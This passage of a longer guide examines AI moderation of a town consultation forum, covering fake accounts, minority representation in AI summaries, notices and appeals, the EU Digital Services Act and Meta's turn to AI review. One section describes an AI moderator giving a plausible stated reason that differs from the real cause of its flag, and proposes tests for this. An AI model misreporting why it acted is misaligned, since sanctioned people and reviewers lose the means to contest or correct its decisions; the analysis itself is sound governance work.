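Even a failed attack can hurt a real minority. With 20 false accounts, the threshold rises to 120 ÷ 5 = 24. The lobbyist still can't claim a place without some real supporters, but the 21 people who want parking for the clinic lose their guarantee. A forum that uses the rule therefore needs some form of identity check and should calculate the threshold from verified participants only.

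### Minority views in AI summaries

Protecting a comment's place on a list doesn't help if the final summary omits it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models, including GPT-5, summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score all 18 summarisers.

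The scoring model is imprecise. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. No general-purpose language model exceeded 0.4, so an organiser who asks a second chatbot whether a summary is fair will learn little.

It is better to ask participants to rate the summary, and to report the ratings separately for each camp. If 80 drivers give a summary an average of 4.5 out of 5 and 20 bus users give it an average of 2, the overall average is 4, which hides the bus users' dissatisfaction.

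Software can still help organisers find omissions. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a measure of "erasure" for comments that participants or facilitators have marked as important:

erasure = sum of [importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause in the summary)]

Suppose the resident's claim that the council has already decided has an importance of 1. If the closest clause is "Residents want clear information", with a similarity of 0.3, the claim adds 0.7 to the total. A clause reporting her suspicion might have a similarity of 0.9, so the claim would add only 0.1. But software that compares texts by topic may also give a high score to "The council has not yet decided", which contradicts her. Zaghouani proposes the measure as a plan to be tested, and a forum should use it only to choose which omissions a person checks.

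### How the Habermas Machine weighs minorities

The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for small groups, is one of the few systems with published figures on how much influence minorities have. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,047 rounds of discussion. In 77% of them, participants disagreed at the start about a proposal such as lowering the voting age.

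The researchers used software to turn each opinion and each group statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then placed the texts on a line from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. If the majority's opinions are at 0 and the minority's are at 100, the closer the group statement is to 100, the more weight it gives the minority.

On average, the minority made up 29% of the group, and its opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After participants wrote critiques and the machine revised the statements, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and that the revision then moves towards the minority.

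These figures are evidence against the fear that the machine ignores minorities. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The measure also covers only which side people are on, but a person can hold the majority position for a minority reason. The angry resident opposes the bus lane, as most of the drivers do. A statement could give opponents their full weight without mentioning the clinic, and the measure would not detect the omission.

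The machine's designers could give minorities more influence by changing how it combines the predicted rankings. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues mention an earlier system tested with several rules, ranging from counting everybody's preferences equally to counting only those of the most dissatisfied participant. The latter rule would protect a lone dissenter, but it would also give great power to anyone who pretended to hate every draft. The researchers also warn that the machine may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, so even a fair rule could treat them unfairly.

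### Should a forum aim for consensus?

Some critics object to the machine's goal of consensus, however fairly it weighs opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and never said that deliberation should be designed to end in it. On this reading, residents might need to agree that everyone may speak and that reasons count, but not about the bus lane.

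Volpe is also concerned about autonomy. A system that searches for the wording most people will endorse may produce an agreement that the participants didn't reach by persuading one another. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) similarly objects that the machine relegates humans to a secondary role.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces people to agree. But the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and vague wording is an easy way to increase it. Almost everyone could endorse "Residents want a high street that works for all", but the council would learn nothing from it. The later paper concedes that in large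 groups the same method might produce bland statements with little substance. The reply also leaves the concern about autonomy largely unanswered, because participants in the experiments never spoke to each other.

A forum can reduce the problem by asking for disagreement as well as agreement. Zaghouani would require every summary to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflicts that remain. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system that reports a failure to agree as a result, along with the reasons for each position. Its participants are AI agents playing the people a policy would affect, so it offers a format for reporting disagreement but no evidence about what real residents think. The council has to decide on the bus lane and can do so by a vote even if residents don't agree, but it needs to know what they disagree about.

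An AI can also bring up a minority view during the discussion. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, describes a system in which people in the minority privately tell an AI their opinion, and the AI presents it to the group as its own. This protects a nervous speaker but hides that a real person holds the view. In a public consultation, the AI should attribute the opinion to a participant who prefers not to be named. Inventing opposition seems less useful, because the review cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate had only limited effects when its main task was to challenge the majority.

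### Do calm, reasoned discussions favour the powerful?

All these methods assume that people have already put their views in a form the forum accepts. In the 1990s, two political theorists argued that the accepted form itself keeps some people out.

Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries showing that men and people of higher status tended to speak more and have more influence. She argued that some people are more likely than others to be listened to, however good their reasons are. Appeals to calm and moderation can make this worse by giving the people in charge a respectable reason to dismiss anyone who sounds angry. Sanders proposed more room for testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way without having to look for common ground first.

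Iris Marion Young similarly argued that norms favoring orderly, unemotional argument match the way educated middle-class people, and especially men, learn to speak. Listeners may take anger or tears as signs that a speaker is not being objective. Young wanted forums to value greeting (publicly acknowledging one another), rhetoric and storytelling. A story can explain a situation to people who have never been in it. A healthy driver learns more from the resident's account of lifting her father out of the car than from the statement "parking provision is inadequate."

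Young later wrote an imagined exchange between a deliberative democrat and an activist who refuses to join official discussions because their agendas leave existing injustices unquestioned. The resident makes a similar complaint when she says the council has already decided. If a moderator rules her complaint off-topic, the ruling confirms the activist's suspicion.

The deliberative democrat Seyla Benhabib accepted that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong in everyday conversation but thought they could not be the official language of public institutions. A law applies to everyone, so it has to be justified by reasons everyone can examine. If a moving story were enough to justify a law, people with less moving stories would lose out.

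Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that passion and reason are not opposites, and that heated speech can put a neglected issue on the agenda so that people start to reason about it. They discussed a 1993 speech by Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black US senator, against renewing a patent on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. Her angry, personal speech led senators to reverse an earlier vote.

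John Dryzek accepted stories, rhetoric and emotional speech as long as they coerce no one and connect a particular experience to something more general. This is the most useful reply for a moderator because it suggests what to ask. The resident's story is about one father and one parking space, so an AI moderator could ask whether other patients depend on the space. That would help her turn the story into a reason that the council has to answer.

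The jury research is about who speaks and who is listened to, so it doesn't show that civility rules cause the inequality. If listeners discount a cleaner's opinion whatever her tone, allowing her to be angry won't help her much, and guaranteeing her a turn to speak might help more. The evidence that moderation systems disproportionately flag people who describe racism supports the critics more directly, because those systems penalise the testimony itself.

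Stories also make it easier to participate in bad faith. The false identities in the Zurich experiment worked because readers can't check a stranger's account of her own life. Giving testimony extra weight gives liars a reason to invent it, and may also pressure sincere people to reveal private matters such as a parent's illness. Moderators should therefore accept stories but not require them, and organisers should check any factual claim in a story before basing a decision on it.

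Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. They want AI to maintain civility without suppressing real disagreement, for example by flagging potentially offensive language and suggesting other wording. That could help someone who struggles to write. But if the AI always suggests the same measured style, it will enforce the norm Young criticised. The suggestions should be optional, and declining one should not affect where a comment appears.

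### Can models recognise stories and emotion?

A moderator can value stories only if it recognises them. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Frey, Puschmann and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether open-weight language models can recognise them. It distinguished the classic qualities of deliberation, such as rationality and civility, from alternative ones, such as emotion and storytelling.

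The alternative qualities are harder to detect because they are often implicit and few comments have them. If 5% of comments tell a story, a model that labels every comment "no story" will be right 95% of the time but find no stories. Frey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models can identify these qualities reliably.

They then applied the model with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive and appealed to the common good. Other users were more often uncivil and expressed more humour and negative emotion, but they also responded to one another more.

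This pattern fits what Sanders and Young described. A forum that ranked these comments by civility and rationality would tend to put public speakers at the top and ordinary users further down, including many who were answering each other. The researchers tested the model's accuracy separately, so the 64,223 comments are evidence only of how people write. Climate arguments on X may also differ from a town's discussion of a bus lane.

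Recognising a story is also much easier than judging whether it is true or relevant, so a forum shouldn't use such labels to score individual comments. It could use them to check its lists and summaries. If 20% of all comments about the bus lane tell a personal story but only 2% of those on the first page do, the organisers should look at how the ranking works.

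## Explaining sanctions and hearing appeals

If a moderator hides the angry resident's comment and tells her only that it "violated community guidelines", she can't tell whether the problem was the word "liars", her claim that the council has already decided, or a mistake by the software. She doesn't know what to change or what to dispute in an appeal.

Many people are in her position. Koshy and colleagues cite a survey of Reddit users whose posts moderators had recently removed. About 60% thought the removal was unfair, and 73% had not suspected it would happen. Just under half said they had read the rules before posting, so reading the rules was not always enough to predict how moderators would apply them.

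### What a notice should contain

A statement of reasons is the notice that tells a sanctioned person what the moderator did, under which rule and on what facts. It should cover seven points:

1. What the participant did, in terms that anyone can check
2. The passage concerned
3. The rule
4. The measure and how long it lasts
5. Whether an AI found the breach, chose the measure or both
6. What the participant can do to put things right
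7. How to appeal, to whom and by when

The bus-lane forum could send the angry resident this notice:

> Your comment of 4 May about the bus lane is on hold, so other participants can't see it. It calls the councillors "liars who made up their minds a year ago", and our third rule is "Criticise what people have done, without insulting them." An AI system found this passage and put the comment on hold. Nobody on our staff has looked at it yet. The hold will end as soon as you replace the word "liars", for example with a description of what the councillors did. You can keep your claim that the council has already decided, and everything you wrote about parking and the clinic. The hold doesn't affect your votes or your other comments. If you think we have applied the rule wrongly, you can press "Appeal" or phone us before the forum closes. A reviewer who doesn't work for the council will answer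 within one working day.

The resident can check every statement of fact in this notice. "We removed your comment for trolling" would be a claim about her motives that she knows is false but can't disprove. The notice also separates her insult from her accusation, so she has less reason to conclude that the forum bans criticism of the council.

The AI moderator quotes the rule because a link to general guidelines seems to work badly. *Who, Why, and How* cites research in which people found a removal less fair when the notice only referred them to such guidelines. The rule's wording may matter too. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) analysed 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities and found that members spoke more favourably of how moderators ran a community if its rules emphasised what people may do over what they may not. The study adjusted for factors such as community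 size and topic, but well-run communities may simply be more likely to write rules this way.

A notice to the polite man is harder to write because no single comment contains his offence. It would have to record that he asked for evidence, a neighbour posted a traffic study, he asked for the same evidence two days later, and he didn't reply when the moderator asked what the study hadn't answered. The moderator could bar him from requesting that evidence again for a week unless he first explains what is wrong with the study.

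### Do explanations change what people do?

In 2019, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied explanations for removed posts on Reddit. According to Koshy and colleagues, the study found that explanations were associated with a slightly lower probability that someone would break the rules again. The explanations may have caused this, or moderators who explain removals may also run calmer communities.

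*Who, Why, and How* covers 11.8 million removal notices that 9.3 million Reddit users received between January 2021 and December 2025. The researchers compared people's posting before and after a notice and scored three possible reactions from 0 to 1:

- Self-censorship is an unusually steep fall in posting. Someone whose posting drops to about a sixth of its earlier level scores 0.5, and someone who posts as much as before scores about 0.07.
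- Resistance means that moderators keep acting against an unusually large share of the person's later posts.
- Compliance is the absence of both.

People who heard from a bot complied more and censored themselves less than people who heard from a moderator's personal account or from a "modteam" account, which represents a community's moderators collectively. Their average compliance score was 0.045 higher than the personal-account group's and 0.078 higher than the modteam group's. Their average self-censorship score was 0.072 and 0.085 lower, respectively. Resistance hardly differed, because most people in every group had no further trouble with moderators.

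The researchers suggest that people take a bot's notice less personally. They think notices from collective accounts do worst because people can't tell whether a person or a program sent them, which makes an appeal seem impossible. If the researchers are right, an AI moderator should not sign its notices "The moderation team".

However, the study is observational, and moderators don't assign cases to bots at random. Over half of the bot notices concerned account problems, compared with about 15% of the notices from personal accounts. Users can solve some of these problems, such as having an account that is too new, just by waiting. The bots' advantage persisted within each category of breach, but bots may have handled the clearest cases in each.

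The researchers counted an account as a bot if its name contained "bot" or "auto", which will have misclassified some accounts. Most of these bots were probably scripts like AutoModerator that send a fixed text when a post meets some condition, so the results are weak evidence about a language model that interprets a comment and writes its own notice. Compliance also only means that moderators didn't act again, so a manipulator who has learned to avoid detection counts as compliant, as does someone who has reformed.

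Longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, and the link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Yet notices that explained causes were associated with less resistance overall, so the problem may be the length rather than the explanation. Moderators may also write more to people they expect to be difficult, which would also link length to resistance. Most of the other links between wording and behaviour varied little with the circumstances. Of the 480 such variations the researchers tested, only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

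For a serious breach, a forum can keep the message short and link to the details. Someone who threatens another participant might read: "We removed your comment because it threatens a participant. You can't post for seven days. You can read the full reasons and appeal here." The forum still has to provide the full reasons, because an appeal depends on them.

### Reasons for saying little

Some moderators prefer to explain less. In interviews that Koshy and colleagues cite, some Reddit moderators saw openness as a virtue, while others worried that it would lead to more antisocial behaviour. That worry is reasonable when the offender is a deliberate manipulator. If the lobbyist learns from a notice that software linked his twenty accounts because they all voted within ten minutes, he will spread his next votes over a day. Reasons also give people something to dispute, and the polite man could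 wear out the moderators with appeals as he wore out his neighbour.

Polis doesn't tell authors whether the owner accepted their comments. The Computational Democracy Project advises owners to draw up a basic rubric, partly to tell participants what to expect, but a rubric doesn't explain individual decisions. If the owner rejects 300 comments that repeat others, not telling their authors does little harm, because everyone can still vote on the same ideas. But the resident may be the only person to claim that the council has already decided, and Polis wouldn't tell her if the owner rejected her comment.

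Withholding an explanation also hinders a manipulator less than it hinders the resident. The lobbyist can use twenty accounts to post twenty versions of a comment and see which ones appear, while the resident has one account and may not realise that anything is wrong.

A forum can usually tell people what they did without revealing how it found out. It could tell the twenty accounts that it has not been able to confirm that each belongs to a different eligible resident, that it will leave their votes out of the provisional count until it can, and how to confirm. Twenty real shopkeepers would then know what to do, and a lobbyist running the accounts would learn nothing about the timing clue. Civility rules involve no detection method worth hiding, and a notice succeeds if a troll learns from it that he may not insult bus users and stops.

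Software could also reduce the labour by automatically sending the author a link to the matching comment when an owner rejects a duplicate. The author could then object if the two comments give different reasons. For example, the resident could object if the owner had merged her point about the clinic with one about shoppers.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A clear notice can still be wrong about why the AI acted. Suppose the resident's comment also contains the phrase "ain't nobody asked us", and the model flags it because it has learned to associate such grammar with abuse. When prompted for a reason, the model writes that the comment insults the councillors. This explanation looks sound because the comment does insult them, but when the resident removes the insult, the model flags the comment again.

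A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by producing a likely continuation of what came before. If the verdict comes first, the explanation only has to sound right for that verdict, and it is not a record of the calculations that led there. Asking for the reasoning first may help, but the model can still be influenced by features it doesn't mention.

Organisers can test stated reasons by taking a sample of flagged comments, rewriting only the passage quoted in each notice to remove the stated problem, and submitting the comments again. If 30 out of 100 are still flagged, the notices for those 30 gave at best part of the reason. Organisers should run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary. The test is similar to the paired-comment test for bias, and it can't prove that a reason is correct, since rewriting a passage may accidentally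 remove the real cause.

*MoMoE* takes a different approach and builds explanations from a record of the decision. In one version, the system works as follows:

1. Five small language models each specialise in one kind of breach, such as incivility or bad-faith argument.
2. Software gives each model a weight according to how relevant it seems to the comment.
3. Each model votes on whether to remove the comment. If the models in favour hold more than half of the weight, the system recommends removal.
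4. The system logs every vote and its confidence.
5. GPT-4o turns the log into a short explanation for a human moderator.

In the paper's example, the explanation recommends a human review for hate speech. It reports "low consensus" (two out of five models). The incivility model had the largest weight, 0.35, and the system's confidence in removal was 0.58. A moderator can see at once that the case was close, which a fluent paragraph about hate speech might have hidden.

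The researchers checked 120 explanations by hand, and all of them matched the logs. But the logs record only how each small model voted, not why. GPT-4o itself infers which phrases might have caused the problem. "Hate speech" is also not the name of any of the five specialisms. A forum that copied such phrases into a notice would be presenting one model's guess about other models as the reason for a sanction. The researchers also didn't test whether the explanations help moderators make better decisions.

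A simpler design makes the stated reason a condition of the sanction. The model only checks whether a comment insults someone and, if so, quotes the passage. Ordinary software then holds every comment with a quoted insult and no others. Nobody knows why the model flagged the passage, but the resident and a human reviewer can read it and judge for themselves whether it is insulting.

### What EU law requires

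The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes some of these safeguards compulsory. The table summarises three of its articles, based on the text published by the Council of the European Union.

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A statement of reasons for removing or demoting content, or for suspending an account, because of illegality or a breach of the service's terms | Hosting services of any size |
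| 20 | A free electronic complaints system, open for at least six months after a decision | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises |
| 23 | A temporary suspension, after a warning, for people who frequently post manifestly illegal content or file manifestly unfounded complaints | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises |

A hosting service stores what its users post, and an online platform also makes it available to the public. A small enterprise is broadly one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

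Article 17 covers most of the seven points. A notice must give the facts, the rule and why the content breaks it, the measure and, where relevant, its duration. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to appeal. It doesn't have to say how the person can put things right, so a forum should add that. The duty applies only if the service has the person's electronic contact details, so an anonymous participant may have no right to a notice. The Act also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which reflects a narrow version of the argument that explanations help manipulators.

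Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving them solely to automated tools. An AI can still impose the original sanction on its own. The supervision requirement could also allow someone to approve an AI's draft answers in a few seconds each, which would give the resident little protection.

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, people who lose a complaint can go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. The body's decision doesn't bind either side. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. A decision normally takes up to 90 days, which is too slow for a month-long consultation. Such a forum needs its own reviewer who can answer within a day or so, and the forum should settle all pending appeals before it reports the result.

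Article 23 comes closest to dealing with bad faith. Before suspending someone, a platform has to consider how many offending items the person posted, how serious they were, and what share of the person's posts they made up. Considering the share protects people who post often. The platform also has to consider the person's intention, but only "where it is possible to identify it".

Trolling and sealioning are usually legal, so Article 23 rarely applies to them directly, but a forum could use the same criteria for its own suspensions. The article also covers repeated appeals. If someone frequently files manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing that person's complaints for a reasonable time.

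Whether the Act covers the bus-lane forum depends on who runs it and where. The Act applies to services offered to people in the EU and, in general, to kinds of service normally provided for payment. A free forum on a council's own server may fall outside it, while a company that hosts such forums commercially is probably covered. If only invited residents can see a discussion, its host would probably have to give them statements of reasons but not a complaints system. These duties may also change. According to Roschier's *Digital Omnibus*, a law firm briefing, the European Commission plans further reviews of EU digital law, including the Act, between 2026 and 2029.

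### Human reviewers and juries

A human reviewer adds little protection if she accepts every AI suggestion. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, an experiment with 450 people. Each participant saw 12 social-media posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to report the illegal ones under the correct legal provision. One group worked without AI, a second saw a single AI-suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw AI-generated arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

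When the AI was wrong, people who saw balanced arguments chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, the single suggestion led to faster decisions. But compared with working unaided, the single suggestion didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse.

These people were reporting posts, not deciding appeals, and trained reviewers may be harder to mislead. But the remedy is easy to apply to appeals. The resident's reviewer could first see her comment, the rule and her appeal, along with the best arguments on each side. The reviewer would see the AI's verdict only after writing down their own.

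Reviewers who belong to the moderating team may also share its habits. Koshy and colleagues cite a study of Slashdot, a technology news site, in which moderators reviewed one another's decisions and judged 92% of them fair. People whose own posts were removed are naturally less likely to call the decisions fair, so we can't tell from either group's opinion whether the decisions were right.

Koshy and colleagues surveyed 798 ordinary members of r/changemyview on the rules and on 1,876 comments that other members had reported. For four of the five rules, more than 70% of respondents rated their support at least four out of five. They agreed much less with how moderators applied the rules. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was only slightly higher when members tried to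 predict what the moderators had done. This suggests that giving members a say in individual cases would help more than rewriting the rules, and the researchers mention juries as one way to do so.

A participant jury could read the comment, the rule and both sides' arguments, then vote on whether the comment broke the rule. Koshy and colleagues cite one study in which users considered jury decisions more just than an algorithm's, and another in which people considered expert panels more legitimate than juries. Both studies concern how people perceive the decisions, not how accurate the decisions are.

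Juries can also reproduce the forum's majority. If organisers draw five jurors at random from 80 drivers and 20 bus users, the jury has about a 32% chance of containing no bus users. Even with 12 jurors, the chance is about 6%. Organisers should therefore draw jurors from each opinion group, and the jury should not see the writer's name. It should decide only whether a passage broke a rule, because jurors can't observe a stranger's motives any better than a moderator can.

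A jury takes time to assemble, so it suits an appeal against a ban better than an appeal over a held comment. One independent reviewer is enough for a comment held because it used the word "liars".

### Meta's move from human to AI review

Facebook and Instagram are a large test of how much content review AI can take over from people. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that their owner, Meta, would cut back on the outside firms whose staff help check posts. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI already did half of the company's content review. Meta planned for AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*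 (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its newer AI systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says it will deploy such systems only once they consistently do better than its current methods, and that people will continue to play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

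Those test results offer little reassurance for a deliberative forum. Meta's examples are scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation, stolen accounts and fake shops. Most of these cases involve establishing a fact, such as whether a web address is genuine, and none requires judging whether somebody in a political argument is sincere. Meta's promise about appeals also refers to disabled accounts, not single posts, although Article 20 requires staff to supervise both kinds of appeal in the EU.

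APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critical article from a civil-society network, describes slow or inadequate responses to appeals as a long-standing failure of large platforms, especially in countries with little influence over them. It warns that cuts to safety teams will put users in those countries at greater risk. On this account, human review was already failing many people before AI replaced it, so appeals need human reviewers who have enough time and know the local language and politics.

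### What error and appeal figures can show

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. This is a percentage of all content, not of all removals, so it can be low even when many removals are mistakes. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments and its moderator removes 20, of which 10 broke no rule. The mistaken removals are only 0.1% of all comments but half of all removals.

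The same reports mention a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much prohibited content remains on its platforms. If that AI and the AI that enforces the rules misread the same dialect, the measurements won't reveal the problem.

Appeals provide a partial check on moderators' decisions. In the experiment by Atreja and colleagues on r/pics, moderators granted 90 of 880 appeals against permanent bans, or about 10%. The share of all bans that were wrong could be higher or lower, because most banned users may never appeal, and moderators may forgive someone who deserved the ban.

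The share of sanctions reversed on appeal can be much lower than the share that were wrong. Suppose a moderator sanctions 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. Five of those 20 appeal, as do 15 of the other 80, and the reviewer decides every case correctly. She will reverse 25% of the appealed sanctions but only 5% of all sanctions, while the true error rate is 20%. If people who write the forum's language poorly seldom appeal, the uncorrected mistakes will fall mostly on them. A forum should therefore have reviewers examine a random sample of unappealed sanctions as well as the appeals.

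Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to report, at least once a year, how many complaints they received, how long they took to decide them and how many decisions they reversed. Providers that use automated moderation must also report indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error.

Outside bodies can check individual cases. Meta's Oversight Board reviews some of the company's decisions and recommends changes. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. Because the 80% includes recommendations Meta only agreed to explore, it doesn't show how often the Board changed anything. Meta does report, for example, that the Board's recommendations led it to send more specific notices to people whose content it removes after a formal report from a government.

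### Publishing what the moderator rejected

A town forum is small enough to publish its moderation decisions in full. The Polis data export includes rejected comments, so an outsider could count how many criticised the council and compare them with accepted comments from the other side. The Computational Democracy Project recommends telling participants in advance that the organisers will release the data, so the council would know from the start that people could see which comments it rejected.

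Since the export comes out only after the vote, a forum could also publish a log every few days that lists the rule behind each rejection, whether an AI or a person made the decision, and the result of any appeal. Participants could then object while the discussion is still open. They could also spot inconsistent decisions, such as holding back one person's post for using the word "liars" but letting through another's that uses it too.

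If a moderator rejects a comment because it contains somebody's home address, publishing the full, unedited record would reveal the address anyway. Organisers should remove private information and threats against named people before they release the data, and mark where they have done so. An independent auditor could check the unedited version to confirm that the organisers didn't also remove ordinary criticism. The published log also shouldn't attach names to sanctions, because a list of offenders would punish people a second time and might frighten others away.

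### Will people join a forum that AI moderates?

Notices and appeals help only people who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,850 people in Germany. They were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

The survey didn't test how suitable any actual AI output was. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, so experience might reassure some sceptics, but people have to decide whether to join before they have it. The survey also asked about AI that helps with deliberation, and people may object more strongly to an AI that can silence them. The Reddit users who complied after a bot's notice are weak evidence here, because they had already joined a site where bots are common.

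If AI sceptics stay away, the forum's results will be skewed before the moderator judges any comments. For example, if 40 of 100 interested residents distrust AI and half of them stay home, the forum loses 20 sceptics. The council's critics will then be underrepresented if people who distrust AI also tend to distrust the council.

The council could reduce this loss by letting people contribute through a human moderator, on paper or by phone, under the same rules and with the same right of appeal. The invitation should explain what the AI may do alone and which decisions a person makes. The angry resident, who already suspects the council has made up its mind, may still distrust a system the council chose. She may be more willing to join if someone outside the council appoints the reviewers and the invitation names them.
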